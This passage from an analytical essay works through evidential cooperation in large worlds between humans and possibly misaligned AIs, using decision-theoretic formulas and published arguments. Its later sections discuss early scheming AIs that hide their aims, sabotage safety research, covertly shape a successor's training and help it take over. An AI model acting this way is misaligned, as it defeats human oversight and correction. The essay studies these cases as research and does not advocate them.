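The level matters only in the last row. Her choice there is evidence of less than one additional giver, so her own sacrifice outweighs everything else. A human and an AI dealing only with each other need a substantial correlation for the same reason. The human's own sacrifice is then the only loss, and the condition is again *c* > *k*/*g*.

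Correlation with like-minded agents thus weakens the case for giving. If an AI has many copies that share its goals, *c_s* is close to 1 for those copies. To justify giving, it then needs a stronger correlation with humans than a lone AI would, because its choice to give is evidence that all its copies will make the same sacrifice.

Finnveden argues, however, that most of the evidence his choices provide is about people less like him than exact copies, because those people far outnumber the copies. For example, a thousand exact copies with a correlation of 1 would count for less than a billion like-minded agents with a correlation of 1 in 10,000, since his choice would be evidence about 1,000 choices in the first group and 100,000 in the second. So *c_s* has to be an average over everyone who shares the chooser's values.

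Researchers disagree about the ratio. Finnveden guesses that his decisions are at least 10 percent as much evidence about the decisions of people with other values as about those of people who share his own. With equally large groups, a ratio of 0.1 would justify any gift that benefits the recipients more than ten times as much as it harms the giver. DiGiovanni, who expects much stronger correlations among agents with the same values, would presumably put the ratio lower. If it were 0.001, the benefit would have to be more than a thousand times the harm.

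The size of the groups can matter less than the formula implies. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, imagine a million agents, of whom 10,000 share the chooser's values. Each agent can produce either $1 for its own values or $3 to be divided evenly among all million agents. The chooser's decision raises the probability that another agent makes the same choice by 0.002 if that agent is like-minded and by 0.001 if it isn't. If she produces the $1, her values get about $21 in expectation, almost all of it from like-minded agents who do the same. If she produces the $3, her values get about $30, almost all of it from agents with other values.

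Those agents outnumber her side by 99 to 1, but her side receives only 1 percent of each gift, so the two effects nearly cancel. Sharing would no longer be worthwhile if the cross-values correlation fell below about 0.0007, roughly a third of the same-values correlation. That fraction is close to the ratio of the $1 cost to the $3 benefit, as it would be if the two groups were the same size. Chi and Aldred note that more like-minded agents can make cooperation either more or less attractive, depending on the setup. Large numbers of agents with other values help most if they can aim their gifts at the chooser's values, which may not be possible for agents who can only guess what distant AIs want.

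### Finnveden's estimate

So far, every agent has shared the chooser's values either completely or not at all. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* allows partial overlap. He asks how much more we should value helping a random distant civilization once we take ECL into account. One way to help would be to make AI less likely to treat aliens badly if the AI turns out to be misaligned.

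For each civilization *i*, v(i) is how much we care about a benefit to its values compared with an equal benefit to our own. It is 1 if we care equally and 0 if we don't care at all. The average of v(i) across civilizations is *f*. Without ECL, a 1-unit benefit to a random civilization's values is worth *f* to us, so we should prefer to benefit our own values by *x* units if *x* is larger than *f*.

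ECL adds c(i), the probability that civilization *i* takes the action analogous to ours because we took ours. If it has no analogous action, c(i) is 0. When we benefit our own values by *x*, we get evidence that other civilizations are doing the same for theirs, which is worth *x* × Σ c(i)v(i) to us. When we benefit a random civilization, we get evidence that others are doing that too, which is worth *f* × Σ c(i). We should now prefer our own values only if *x* is larger than *f* × Σ c(i)/Σ c(i)v(i). ECL has therefore multiplied the relative value of helping a random civilization by

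Σ c(i) / Σ c(i)v(i).

To put numbers on this, Finnveden defines two averages of c(i). The first, *a*, gives more weight to civilizations whose values overlap with ours, and *b* gives more weight to those whose values don't. They are graded versions of *c_s* and *c_o*. The multiplier can then be written as

1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f.

He estimates *f* by considering what he might value after more reflection. He gives a one-third chance to fairly simple values, which a third of evolved civilizations might share. He gives a two-thirds chance to complex values, in which case he would care about benefits to other civilizations 10 percent as much as benefits to his own. This makes *f* about 18 percent. He picks one third for *b*/*a*, so the multiplier is 1 + (1/3) × (0.82/0.18), or about 2.5.

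He calls these "pretty wild guesses" and expects more thought would put the multiplier between 1.5 and 10. With *f* at 18 percent, the formula gives about 1.5 when *b*/*a* is 0.1. Even if values made no difference to correlation, so that *b* equaled *a*, the multiplier would be only 5.6. A multiplier of 10 requires *f* to be 10 percent or less, assuming correlation with agents unlike us is no stronger than with agents like us.

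A large multiplier may therefore just mean that we cared very little to begin with. Multiplying it by *f* gives the weight that a random civilization's values should have compared with our own, which is *f* + (*b*/*a*)(1 − *f*). With Finnveden's numbers, this weight rises from 18 to about 45 percent. If *f* were 1 percent instead, the multiplier would be 34, but the weight would be only about 34 percent. Finnveden expects the weight for aliens, as for AIs, to stay below half, and the result from his illustrative numbers is just under that.

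Finnveden says he is "pretty clueless" about *b*/*a*, and points to an argument that people should act as if they correlate with more than exact copies of themselves, because their choices matter more if they do. A reader replied that this doesn't support a high *b*/*a*, because the additional agents might also share the chooser's values, which would give her no reason to promote any others. The reply seems right, because Finnveden needs the ratio and the argument only addresses the level of correlation.

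The estimate of 2.5 leaves out distant civilizations controlled by misaligned AIs. Finnveden thinks including them would at most double the value of helping distant civilizations, because he doesn't expect them to be significantly more numerous than civilizations with evolved values and considers the arguments for cooperating with them weaker. If they were equally numerous, had a third of the average correlation, and shared none of our values, the multiplier would rise from 2.5 to about 3.4.

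This limit depends on how many civilizations misaligned AIs and evolved species each control, as well as on the correlations. If misaligned AIs controlled ten times as many, even a fairly weak correlation with them could more than double the multiplier. The limit applies only to how much we should care about helping random distant civilizations, and Finnveden thinks cooperation with misaligned AIs could still be important for other decisions.

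### A game between types

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) develops a more general model. Each player is a civilization in a separate part of the universe, with a type made up of its values and circumstances. A player knows its own type but can only assign probabilities to the others' types. Treutlein assumes that utilities are additive, meaning that a player's total utility is the sum of what each civilization contributes to it. This fits someone who cares about total happiness across the universe but not someone who cares about average happiness.

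Let *n* be the number of players and p(t′ | t) the probability that a player of type *t* assigns to any other player being of type *t*′. If each type follows a fixed strategy, the expected utility of a player of type *t* is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t),

where u(t′, t) is what a player of type *t*′ contributes by the values of type *t*, and the sum covers all types, including *t* itself. The first term is what the player does for itself, which hardly matters when *n* is large. A compromise then benefits type *t* if its expected gains from other types' cooperation exceed its expected losses from its own type's cooperation. This is the earlier comparison of *M* × *g* with *N* × *k*, extended to any number of types.

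Treutlein models partial similarity by dividing each type into players who decide the same way as the chooser and players whose choices are independent of hers. Only the first group can affect her decision, so doubting that a type is similar has the same effect as believing it has fewer players. This is why *c_o* and *M* appear in the formula only as a product. A person who thinks misaligned AIs are common but barely correlated with her should act like someone who thinks they are rare but strongly correlated.

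He works through an example with two equally likely types. A player who cooperates provides 2 to each type, while a player who defects provides 3 to its own type and nothing to the other. Players of the same type always act alike. With only two players, cooperation is worse than defection even if the types' choices are perfectly correlated, because it is worth 4 and defection 4.5. The other player has a 50 percent chance of being the same type, in which case both lose by cooperating. With ten other players, cooperation is worth 22 and defection 18 under perfect correlation, and cooperation is better as long as the correlation between the types exceeds 0.6. As the number of players grows, this threshold approaches 0.5, the ratio of what a cooperator's own type loses (1) to what the other type gains (2).

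Treutlein also examines which beliefs all players could consistently share, adapting Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players share a belief about how their choices are correlated, and under that belief no player expects to do better conditional on choosing differently. If choices are independent and utilities additive, the only equilibrium is for all players to pursue their own values. If choices can be correlated, any outcome at least as good for every type as that one is also a dependency equilibrium. Players could therefore consistently believe that everyone will cooperate, but many other outcomes are consistent too, and the theorem is not evidence that these correlations exist. Treutlein deliberately does not address how to tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other.

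He also calculates the possible gains from cooperation. Two types can each divide their resources between their own values and the other's, with diminishing returns. They choose the Nash bargaining solution, which here maximizes the product of their gains. The table shows each type's percentage gain compared with everyone pursuing only their own values. In the logarithmic case, each player has a billion units of resources.

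| Probability that another player is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

Doubts about similarity have the same effect as doubts about numbers, so these rows also apply to two equally common types whose cross-values correlation is equal to, a third of, or a ninth of their same-values correlation. With square-root returns, the gain falls from 41 percent at a ratio of one to 5 percent at a ratio of one third, which is Finnveden's guess for *b*/*a*. The gain falls much less with logarithmic returns.

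When returns diminish as a square root, the first resources an agent spends on the other side take little away from its own values and help the other side a great deal, so *k*/*g* starts near zero and rises as the agent gives more. Some help is therefore worthwhile at any positive ratio of correlations, and the ratio determines how much. At a ratio of one third, each type gives up about 5 percent of what it could achieve for its own values and provides about 32 percent of what the other type could achieve for itself. At one ninth, it gives up 0.6 percent and provides 11 percent. A misaligned AI that left humanity a solar system would also give up only a minute fraction of what it could control, so a very weak correlation with agents who value our survival might be enough to justify it.

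These results assume many more players than types. Treutlein points out that if every civilization had its own distinct values, the expected number of players of any one type could stay small however large the universe was. The situation might then resemble a game with only a few players, where tiny correlations are not enough. This could be a serious problem for cooperation with misaligned AIs if the accidents that produce their values make those values vary widely.

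## Which human and AI actions correspond

In Hofstadter's game, every player picks from the same two letters, so it is obvious which choices match. A person who trains AI systems and an AI that controls a distant galaxy don't share a list of options. Before she can estimate how strongly their choices are correlated, she has to decide which of the AI's options would count as doing what she did, which is called the analogous action. The copying probability *c* depends on such an action existing, and Finnveden sets *c* to zero for any civilization that has none.

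### Three levels of description

Corresponding actions can look quite different. Finnveden imagines a planet where supporters of two value systems, A and B, compete for influence. A supporter of A can spend her resources on that contest or on something both sides want, such as preventing extinction. On a distant planet, a supporter of B faces the same choice between B and the shared goal. If she gives up some of the fight for A, the analogous action for him is to give up some of the fight for B. Her side then loses a little influence on her planet and gains a little on his, and both planets get more of what everyone wants. Their actions correspond only if she describes hers as favoring the common good over her own side. If she describes it as doing less for A, he has no corresponding action, because he was already working against A.

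Three levels of description matter most when comparing a human's actions with an AI's. The table applies them to a developer who trains an AI not to be spiteful, in case it turns out misaligned.

| Level | The developer's choice | Agents with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **Concrete act** | Train this AI not to be spiteful | Other civilizations that are building AI |
| **Type of act** | Help other values at a cost to her own | Any agent with something to give, including AIs in power |
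| **Policy or argument** | Accept that helping distant agents is worthwhile because it is evidence that they help too | Any agent that can consider the argument |

*Humans do acausal coordination all the time* notes that many people support higher taxes, including on themselves, but almost nobody voluntarily pays extra. According to the essay, this is because a person cannot point to many others who might pay extra and whose choices are logically connected to hers. It suggests that virtues such as honesty and integrity are different, because people who practice them recognize that their choices are correlated with other people's. Every taxpayer could pay extra, but few seriously consider it. A counterpart must therefore have a matching option and also be an agent that might take it for similar reasons.

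More agents have a counterpart at the broader levels, but the link with each one is weaker, because more steps separate her act from theirs. Suppose that all a developer and a distant AI have in common is that both have considered the argument for helping distant agents. Her act is then evidence about the AI's act only by way of that argument, in three steps:

- If she shapes her AI, there is a 90 percent chance that she has accepted the argument. If she doesn't, there is a 30 percent chance, since she might accept it and hold back for practical reasons. The difference is 0.6.
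- The distant AI accepts the argument with a probability of 30 percent if she does and 20 percent if she doesn't, a difference of 0.1.
- The AI helps evolved species with a probability of 50 percent if it accepts the argument and 10 percent if it doesn't, a difference of 0.4.

If nothing else connects the two acts, the differences multiply, so her act raises the probability that the AI helps by 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2.4 percentage points. A developer in another civilization who faces the same choice will also weigh the same practical questions, such as whether the training would work. Suppose this makes her correlation with developers who share her values 0.12, five times her correlation with the AIs. If there are as many of these developers as AIs, then for her act to be worthwhile, each AI's help must be worth more than five times what each developer gives up, by her values.

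She can't avoid this problem by picking a convenient level of description. Under EDT, she needs the probability of each distant decision given her own, and a description only helps her find decisions that might be linked. Chi and Aldred use "acausal influence" for whatever makes a near-copy more likely to cooperate when you do, and they treat it as a property of particular decisions, not of agents. The same developer and AI could be closely linked in how they judge a mathematical proof but hardly linked in how they spend resources.

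A description can also be so broad that a developer doesn't benefit when an AI's action matches hers. For example, a developer who helps distant AIs and an AI that keeps everything for itself are both acting on their values, but the developer gains only if the AI helps others too.

### Shaping an AI that may turn out misaligned

A good test of these distinctions is Finnveden's idea that humans might give a possibly misaligned AI values that distant misaligned AIs approve of. A modest version is to avoid making the AI spiteful or unwilling to compromise, since either trait could worsen its dealings with other agents. On the other side of the exchange, a misaligned AI that has already taken control of its part of the universe decides whether to use some of its resources to further the values of evolved species, perhaps by sparing its makers.

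The human and AI actions are the same type of act, even though they have almost nothing in common in their details. Each agent can help the other group by giving up something itself, and can treat that choice as evidence that the other group will help in return. But the agents differ in several ways.

| | Human developer | Distant AI in power |
|---|---|---|
| **Stakes** | Research time, and perhaps some progress on alignment | A share of everything it controls |
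| **Options** | Can nudge the values of a system she may not control | Can spend resources directly |
| **When the help matters** | Only if her AI turns out misaligned and gains power | As soon as the AI spends the resources |
| **Knowledge of the other side's values** | Has to guess what distant AIs want | Has seen at least one evolved species, its makers |
| **Role** | A maker who may lose control | A creation that has taken control |

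Human and AI choices can still be analogous when the stakes are unequal, because each side can account for how much it gives and receives. But the correlation between their choices can weaken if one side gives up almost nothing. A developer who adds a few harmless examples to a training set gets little evidence about whether agents like her would give up a galaxy. The problem is smaller if the AI's choice is also minor by its own standards, such as leaving one solar system alone.

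It also doesn't matter much that the developer's help is indirect and may never be needed. If her AI has a one in ten chance of becoming misaligned and powerful, her help is still worth a tenth of what it would be if that outcome were certain.

The analogy fails if one side has no option that helps the other. Finnveden finds it very difficult to work out which changes to a misaligned AI would be good by these standards and which bad. A developer who can't tell the difference can change her AI's values, but she can't choose to help distant AIs. The AI may have such an option but no reason to take it. If it wanted only to keep a reward counter in its own data center running, it would have no universe-wide values to promote through ECL. Finnveden sets *c* to zero for civilizations with purely local values for the same reason.

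The difference in roles matters if the developer's reasons depend on her role. She might train an AI not to be spiteful because a spiteful AI would endanger the people around it, or because she wants insurance against her own failure. An AI that has already won needs no such insurance, so a choice she makes for these reasons is no evidence about what it will do. Even if she also accepts the argument for ECL, her ordinary reasons weaken the evidence. In the earlier example, suppose developers often shaped their AIs for ordinary reasons, so that a developer who did so had only a 60 percent chance of accepting the argument. The first difference would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the correlation with the AI would halve to 1.2 percentage points.

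The AI also knows who won on its planet, but the developer doesn't yet know who will win on hers. One possible remedy is updateless choice, which means following the policy that looked best before learning such facts. The FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests this arguably makes many interactions more symmetric.

An alien species building its first AI has none of these differences in role. It faces nearly the same choice as the human developer and may face her other choices too. Finnveden considers what would follow if humanity gave slightly lower priority to extinction risks other than AI, because aliens might settle the space left empty if humanity died out. Aliens could make the same decision, and some of the space they left empty might go to neighbors who share our values. A misaligned AI in power faces no such choice, because it has already replaced the species whose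 survival was in question.

### How similar the options must be

In estimating how much ECL should increase our concern for distant civilizations, Finnveden assumes that each civilization whose choices are linked to ours also chooses between benefiting its own values by *x* units and benefiting a random civilization by 1 unit, with the same *x* as ours. The closest match would be a civilization that also divides its efforts between aligning its AI and making it more cooperative toward others, and that places a similar relative value on the two. He thinks quite different choices could also be analogous, as long as the other agents weigh their own values against a broad range of values and make similar calculations.

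This assumption roughly means that others would appreciate our help about as much as we would appreciate theirs, and that our opportunity to help is not unusually good or bad. Finnveden calls it "a bit shaky" but acceptable for a first analysis. He is somewhat reassured because a civilization with no analogous action drops out of both sums in his formula, so the result may hold even if many civilizations have none.

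This reassurance holds only if civilizations that share our values are no more likely than others to have an analogous action. Suppose that two of ten civilizations fully share our values, the other eight do not share them at all, and our choices are equally correlated with those of all ten. ECL then makes helping a random civilization five times as valuable to us. If half of each group lacks an analogous action, the multiplier is still five. If both like-minded civilizations have one but half of the other eight lack one, the multiplier falls to three. If all eight lack one, the multiplier falls to one, so ECL adds nothing.

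Misaligned AIs are a clear case of this problem because they are likely to differ from us in both values and options. The problem affects Finnveden's main estimate less because that estimate excludes misaligned AIs, but a person deciding whether to help them can't leave them out.

### AIs in the position humans now occupy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asks when humanity should be happy to hand control to an AI that does not share its goals. He has proposed looking for AIs that face the same decision. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of building an aligned AI.

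Christiano imagines a civilization that simulates a planet like its own and waits for intelligent life to evolve there. Shortly before the simulated people reach their makers' level of maturity, the makers show them the real world and give them control of it. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world and receive one from somebody else. Christiano thinks this would be much better for everyone than a 10 percent risk of extinction.

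Selfish civilizations could spoil the plan by keeping their own world and accepting a second one. Christiano proposes testing the simulated people first and giving control only to those who would have done the same for an alien civilization. The makers could model many individuals and groups facing the relevant choices instead of simulating an entire civilization up to the moment of decision. For humans, this might never require a population above 100,000. If only one civilization in ten passed, the makers would need about ten attempts, and the simulations would take ten times the resources.

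The test has to describe the analogous action quite precisely. One commenter observed that a civilization that would hand control to anyone is a poor recipient, because giving it control amounts to giving control to a random civilization. The makers therefore need recipients who would apply a similar test. This makes "hand over control to those who would pass this same test" a more useful description than "hand over control", which is too broad. But the narrower description refers to itself, and the makers would have to predict how the simulated people would apply it.

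This proposal removes the difference in role between a human and an AI, because both civilizations are deciding whether to trust a successor and each risks losing everything. Christiano would find the moral case for handing over control extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same range of civilizations as humanity. He doubts that small departures, such as simulated planets 10 percent smaller than real ones, would matter much. But the simulated people would have to believe they had evolved naturally, because otherwise their makers would not learn how they would behave in humanity's position.

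The makers are rewarding a choice they have already predicted, which is closer to acausal trade than to superrational cooperation. Correlation matters for other civilizations, whose choices they have not observed. Christiano also gives an argument that could persuade a follower of CDT. The people deciding might themselves be in somebody's simulation, and if they are, acting generously could cause their own makers to release them.

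Christiano does not recommend the plan. He calls it implausible and a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI, and he would strongly prefer an aligned AI because it would leave humanity time to reflect. He guesses that the value of what unaligned AIs achieve on their own terms would make up for about 25 percent of what humanity would lose by building them, but says further thought could move this figure to zero or above 90 percent. The main limitation for the question of correlation is that his simulated people are AIs only because they run on computers. They evolved, live in societies and think of themselves as an ordinary species. Even if their choices were linked to ours, we would learn little from this about an AI that a company had trained on text.

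But a trained AI might also be in a maker's position. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses misaligned AIs that act strategically and hide their aims but have at most a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. More capable models will soon replace them, so an early schemer might try to pass on its goals by influencing its successor's training. Redwood Research doubts that this would usually work. The lab had already failed to give a model the goals it intended, and the AI would have to attempt the same task in secret and with less feedback. It also might not yet know what it values on reflection.

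An early schemer that might fail to make its successor loyal could also give it traits that would be good to have in that case. For example, it could try to make the successor considerate toward evolved species. This choice is much closer to the human developer's than any choice open to an AI already in power, because the schemer and the developer are both unsure of their methods and would both be helping others by shaping a system they may not control.

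### Promises to early AIs

Redwood Research proposes that AI companies make deals with early schemers. A company might promise a donation to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and point out security flaws. The foundation would probably hold most of the money until better tools could show whether the AI had kept the deal. The humans would then have to decide whether to pay an AI that had already helped them and might have no way to make them pay.

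The AI has to act on its estimate of that later decision. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* gives an example in which humans offer half of all future resources and have a 50 percent chance of keeping their word. If the AI halves that probability because it can't fully trust what it has seen, the offer is worth only an eighth of future resources to it. A stronger reason for humans to keep such promises would therefore be valuable, and Redwood Research suggests that acausal considerations might supply one. It argues that a civilization that broke its promises would "decorrelate" itself from civilizations that keep theirs, which would then be less willing to trade with it.

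A reader of the Redwood Research blog objected that it is unclear how a civilization could make its choices less correlated with those of others in a similar situation. If we broke our promises to early AIs, we would get evidence that similar civilizations break theirs too. The objection seems right, because breaking a promise would change what we should expect of those civilizations but not how strongly their choices are correlated with ours. The further claim that other civilizations would refuse to trade with promise-breakers is an argument about reputation or acausal trade. It depends on their ability to predict us and does not require them to reason as we do.

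The objection also shows that the closest counterparts of humans who owe an AI a payment are other civilizations that have built AI, received its help and must now decide whether to pay. They have the same role, option and temptation. The AI that helped is a poor counterpart because it made its main decision earlier. Once humans have verified what it did, paying it gives them no further evidence about whether it cooperated.

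Evidence that other civilizations pay their AIs is good news for us only if those payments promote something we value. According to the reader, they could do so if agents with other values are in power in some places and their early AIs happen to share our values. We would want those agents to treat their AIs well, and treating our own AIs well is evidence that they do. As the reader points out, this is a reason to be generous to early AIs however they behave, so it does not specifically support rewarding those that help.

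Keeping promises could also matter because early AIs may be more willing to help makers they expect to be reliable. If so, more civilizations that keep promises will avoid a takeover, including some that share our values. The reader is unsure whether reliability would have this effect. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* gives some reason to think it would, since capable AIs may have many ways to tell real evidence from manufactured evidence, and so might respond to a higher probability that humans will keep their promises. The AI's help would then depend on its prediction of human behavior, which it could make without reasoning as humans do.

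An early AI's closest counterparts are also other AIs in its position. Redwood Research suggests that an early schemer might cooperate through ECL with early schemers elsewhere that have different values. For example, it could help its successor take over despite disagreeing with that successor's goals, and treat this as evidence that another early schemer is helping a successor that shares the first schemer's goals. Redwood Research notes that the AI would have to accept some controversial philosophy to reason this way. If it did, its correlation with other AIs could give it a reason to reject a deal with humans.

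Redwood Research also considers whether an early AI might cooperate with mature alien civilizations, and says that their decision situations are too different for evidential cooperation. The difference does make a match between concrete acts unlikely. But a weak correlation could remain if both considered the same general argument, and weak correlations can be enough when there are vast numbers of agents. Redwood's conclusion therefore holds only if the difference in situation also removes that correlation, or leaves it far weaker than the AI's correlation with agents that share its values.

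The choices of humans and an early AI may correspond best at the level of general policy. Humans must decide whether to pay an AI that can't force them to, and the AI must decide whether to keep its side of the deal where nobody can check. Both could ask whether to honor an agreement that the other side can no longer enforce. If both answered by thinking about integrity in similar ways, one side's choice would be evidence about the other's. But the deal also gives the AI a stake in a future where humans remain in control, and the AI might cooperate only to protect that stake. Humans might likewise pay only to build a reputation with later AIs. In either case, the choice would reveal little about the other side's integrity.

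Humans also have reasons to pay AIs that don't depend on any analogous action. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* argues that it would be shameful to accept an AI's help and then refuse to pay, and that AIs may matter morally. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends considering deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, without relying on long-term human commitments. An AI that could confirm its payment soon after helping would have much less need to guess how humans will treat it later.

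## Similar reasoning with different values

If a human's actions correspond to an AI's only because both can apply the same general argument, the link between them depends on how similarly they judge that argument. Their values could be completely different. A person who wants the universe full of happy people and an AI that wants it full of paperclips might still agree about whether evidence of what others will do is a reason to act. The case for a link of this kind has four steps:

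1. The argument for helping distant agents with other values is the same whatever one's own values are.
2. Capable AIs will come across this argument.
3. Their response to it depends on ways of reasoning that they share with humans.
4. A human's response is therefore evidence about how AIs respond.

The last step also requires that the person does not yet know what she will conclude, because otherwise she learns nothing new by reaching the conclusion.

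### An argument that works for any values

Finnveden develops the first step by comparing two groups of longtermists, people who prioritize influencing the far future. Upside-focused longtermists mainly want to bring about very good futures, while downside-focused longtermists mainly want to prevent very bad ones, usually by reducing suffering. Suppose an upside-focused person gives up some progress on her own goal in order to reduce suffering, because doing so is evidence that distant downside-focused people will do the same for her goal. The argument works just as well with the goals swapped, so her decision should be as much evidence about downside-focused people as about other upside-focused people.

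If so, each group should be as willing to promote the other's values as its own. According to Finnveden, members of each group should take unusually good opportunities to help the other, choose their work more by comparative advantage and less by values, and avoid gains for their own side that considerably harm the other. The total effort for each set of values might still depend on how many people hold it and accept ECL. He considers the argument more robust for these groups because people in both have thought about ECL in similar ways; nobody can check whether distant misaligned AIs have.

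He also gives a counterargument. A person learns how agents respond to ECL mostly by watching other people, so her own decision may mainly add evidence about agents who are especially like her, and who may well share her values.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a person thinks the share of agents who accept the argument is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If she accepts it, she should think another agent has a two-thirds chance of accepting it too, compared with one third if she rejects it, a difference of 33 percentage points. Once she has seen 100 other people respond, the difference is only about one point. Now suppose her verdict also provides five points of evidence about agents who share her values, and that observing strangers doesn't reduce this evidence. Her correlation with agents who have other values is then about 87 percent of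 her correlation with like-minded agents before the 100 observations, and about 17 percent after them.

The same is true of AIs. If human responses are evidence of how AIs respond, she already has most of that evidence from the responses she has seen, and her own response adds just one more example.

Finnveden is quite uncertain which argument is right. He suspects that his actions are somewhat less evidence about people with other values, "but not a huge amount less". Averaging over his uncertainty gives him the estimate of at least 10 percent, which means he should care at least 10 percent as much about their values as about his own. Someone who thought there was a one in ten chance that values make no difference would reach that figure even if she otherwise expected no link with people of other values.

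However, this shortcut works only if her correlation with like-minded people is the same in both cases. Suppose her correlation with everyone is 1 in 1,000 if values make no difference. If values do matter, it is 1 in 100 with people who share hers and zero with everyone else. With a one in ten chance of the first case, her average correlation is 1 in 10,000 with people of other values and about 91 in 10,000 with like-minded people. The ratio is then about 1 percent, not the 10 percent the shortcut gives. Her expected gains and losses depend on these averages, so she should average each correlation before taking the ratio.

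The 10 percent estimate is about people. In *Are our choices analogous to AI choices?*, Finnveden considers a link with AIs less likely.

### Are rationality and values independent?

Oesterheld supports the first step by treating rationality and values as independent. A large universe should then contain many agents who reason alike but want different things. If good reasoning led every agent to the same values, rational agents would have little need to compromise with one another.

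But independence could mean either that any degree of rationality can go with any values, or that, among the agents that actually exist, knowing how an agent reasons doesn't help predict what it wants. The first can be true without the second. For example, any height can go with any native language, but a very tall person is still more likely than average to be a native Dutch speaker. Likewise, the fact that a brilliant reasoner could have strange goals does not show that agents who reason as we do have a representative mix of values. The argument for a human–AI link needs something close to the second kind of independence.

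The argument's recommendations also depend on how common an agent's values are. Finnveden considers people who think that a good future requires many complex, specifically human things to go right, but that suffering is bad regardless. Far more aliens might share their concern about suffering than their vision of a good future. If ten times as many shared the concern, but those aliens were on average only half as correlated with these people, ECL would make reducing suffering five times as valuable relative to pursuing the vision.

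Two agents could therefore judge the argument in the same way and still act differently. If training left an AI with very unusual goals, few agents would share them, so its decision to give would be evidence of sacrifices by only a few like-minded agents. But few agents could guess what it wanted, so it might have little to gain. A human with common values would be in the opposite situation. The argument applies whatever values an agent holds, provided it cares about distant places, but it depends on how many others hold those values and how easily others can promote them.

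### Would an AI respond as a person does?

The second step seems plausible for very capable AIs. Finnveden expects future agents to be better placed than we are to act on ECL, because they will know much more about which values exist elsewhere and will decide directly what to do with the universe. It is less clear that early AIs will consider ECL. He suggests it might be good to stop them from considering it until both they and humans can handle it better, since agents can harm themselves by making commitments or learning certain facts too soon.

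Developers could also influence an AI's response. Finnveden lists making misaligned AI sympathetic to ECL as a possible way to improve how it treats distant civilizations. This would lead more AIs to act on the argument, but it might not link their verdicts to ours. An AI that accepted ECL only because of its training would not be relying on reasoning it shares with humans. A developer who trained an AI this way would get evidence that other developers were doing the same, so the link would be between developers.

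The third step is harder to defend. Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that sharing a decision theory is not enough to link two agents' choices, although Oesterheld often seems to assume it is. He says the agents must also process information similarly enough to form the same beliefs about whether they are linked, and they must have seen compatible evidence. He calls choices that meet these conditions "decision-entangled" and thinks people underestimate how contrived this situation is.

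His example is Alice, a human who accepts a theory like EDT. She might respond differently to the same fact depending on her mood, or on the status, appearance or voice of the person who tells her. Two versions of Alice who hear the same fact on different days might not end up with linked beliefs.

Buhler says the same of himself. On an ambitious day, he would list the conditions for entanglement, look for evidence that he and the other player meet them, and calculate whether to cooperate. On another day, he would decide that entanglement was too unlikely to be worth investigating, and defect. If a person's choices are only loosely linked from one day to the next, they seem unlikely to be closely linked to an AI's.

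The best reply is that this fragility weakens all correlations, including those with like-minded agents. Buhler treats entanglement as all-or-nothing for simplicity, but accidents of mood can weaken it without eliminating it. Suppose such accidents settle nine decisions out of ten, whatever the agent's values. An agent's correlations with those who share its values and with those who don't both fall to a tenth, so the ratio between them stays the same. With enough agents, that ratio determines whether giving is worthwhile. Fragility is therefore a serious problem for one human and one AI who each hope the other will find the same argument convincing, but a much smaller one for ECL. To undermine ECL, a critic has to show that agents who reason alike also tend to want the same things.

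### Why similar reasoners might share values

Buhler makes this argument too, in two steps. First, if two agents' decisions are entangled, the most likely reason is a shared origin, such as similar experiences, genes or architecture. They are much less likely to have started out differently and come to reason alike. Second, whatever made them reason alike probably also had a large influence on their values. So if Alice's decisions are entangled with another agent's, that is strong evidence that the other agent's values are closer to Alice's than a random agent's would be.

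Buhler supports the first step with a thought experiment. Alice, who has just eaten lunch, plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against her pre-lunch self and another against a random superrational agent with no common origin. Almost anyone would bet that she is more likely to be entangled with her earlier self. Buhler also draws an analogy to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike are probably related. Unrelated species sometimes evolve similar features, but this is much rarer.

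DiGiovanni reaches a similar conclusion from a model of how agents make decisions, and Buhler says an earlier version of DiGiovanni's work makes Buhler's case better than he does himself. DiGiovanni thinks his doubts about ECL probably apply to advanced superintelligences as well as to humans and early AIs. If he is right, we can't defend the argument for ECL by supposing that superintelligences would reason more carefully than we do and depend less on mood and background.

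But the lunch example shows only that any one near-copy is more likely to be entangled with Alice than any one stranger is. There may be so many more strangers than near-copies that most of the agents entangled with Alice are strangers, even though any one stranger probably isn't entangled with her.

The comparison with animals has a similar problem. Two animals on Earth that look alike are usually related, because all animals on Earth have common ancestors. If two animals on planets that had never been in contact looked alike, they would almost certainly have evolved the resemblance separately. Nothing has traveled between the agents in ECL either, so they can have similar origins but not a common one.

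Similarity of origin comes in degrees, so a more careful version of Buhler's argument would be that agents with more similar histories tend to be more alike in both reasoning and values. This seems right, and it's a good reason to expect a stronger correlation with like-minded agents, though it doesn't establish how much stronger. People provide some evidence that the difference need not be extreme. Upside- and downside-focused longtermists are the same species, often have similar educations, and weigh the same arguments about ECL, yet they disagree about what matters most. Similar origins can evidently produce similar ways of reasoning without producing the same values. This is less reassuring about AIs, whose origins differ from ours in ways that could affect both their reasoning and their values.

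### When values enter the decision

Even if the general argument is neutral, an agent's values may affect whether it acts on that argument. A downside-focused person might accept ECL but decide that her own cause is too urgent for her to spare any resources. A misaligned AI might accept ECL but find no way to help anyone else without giving up too much of what it values.

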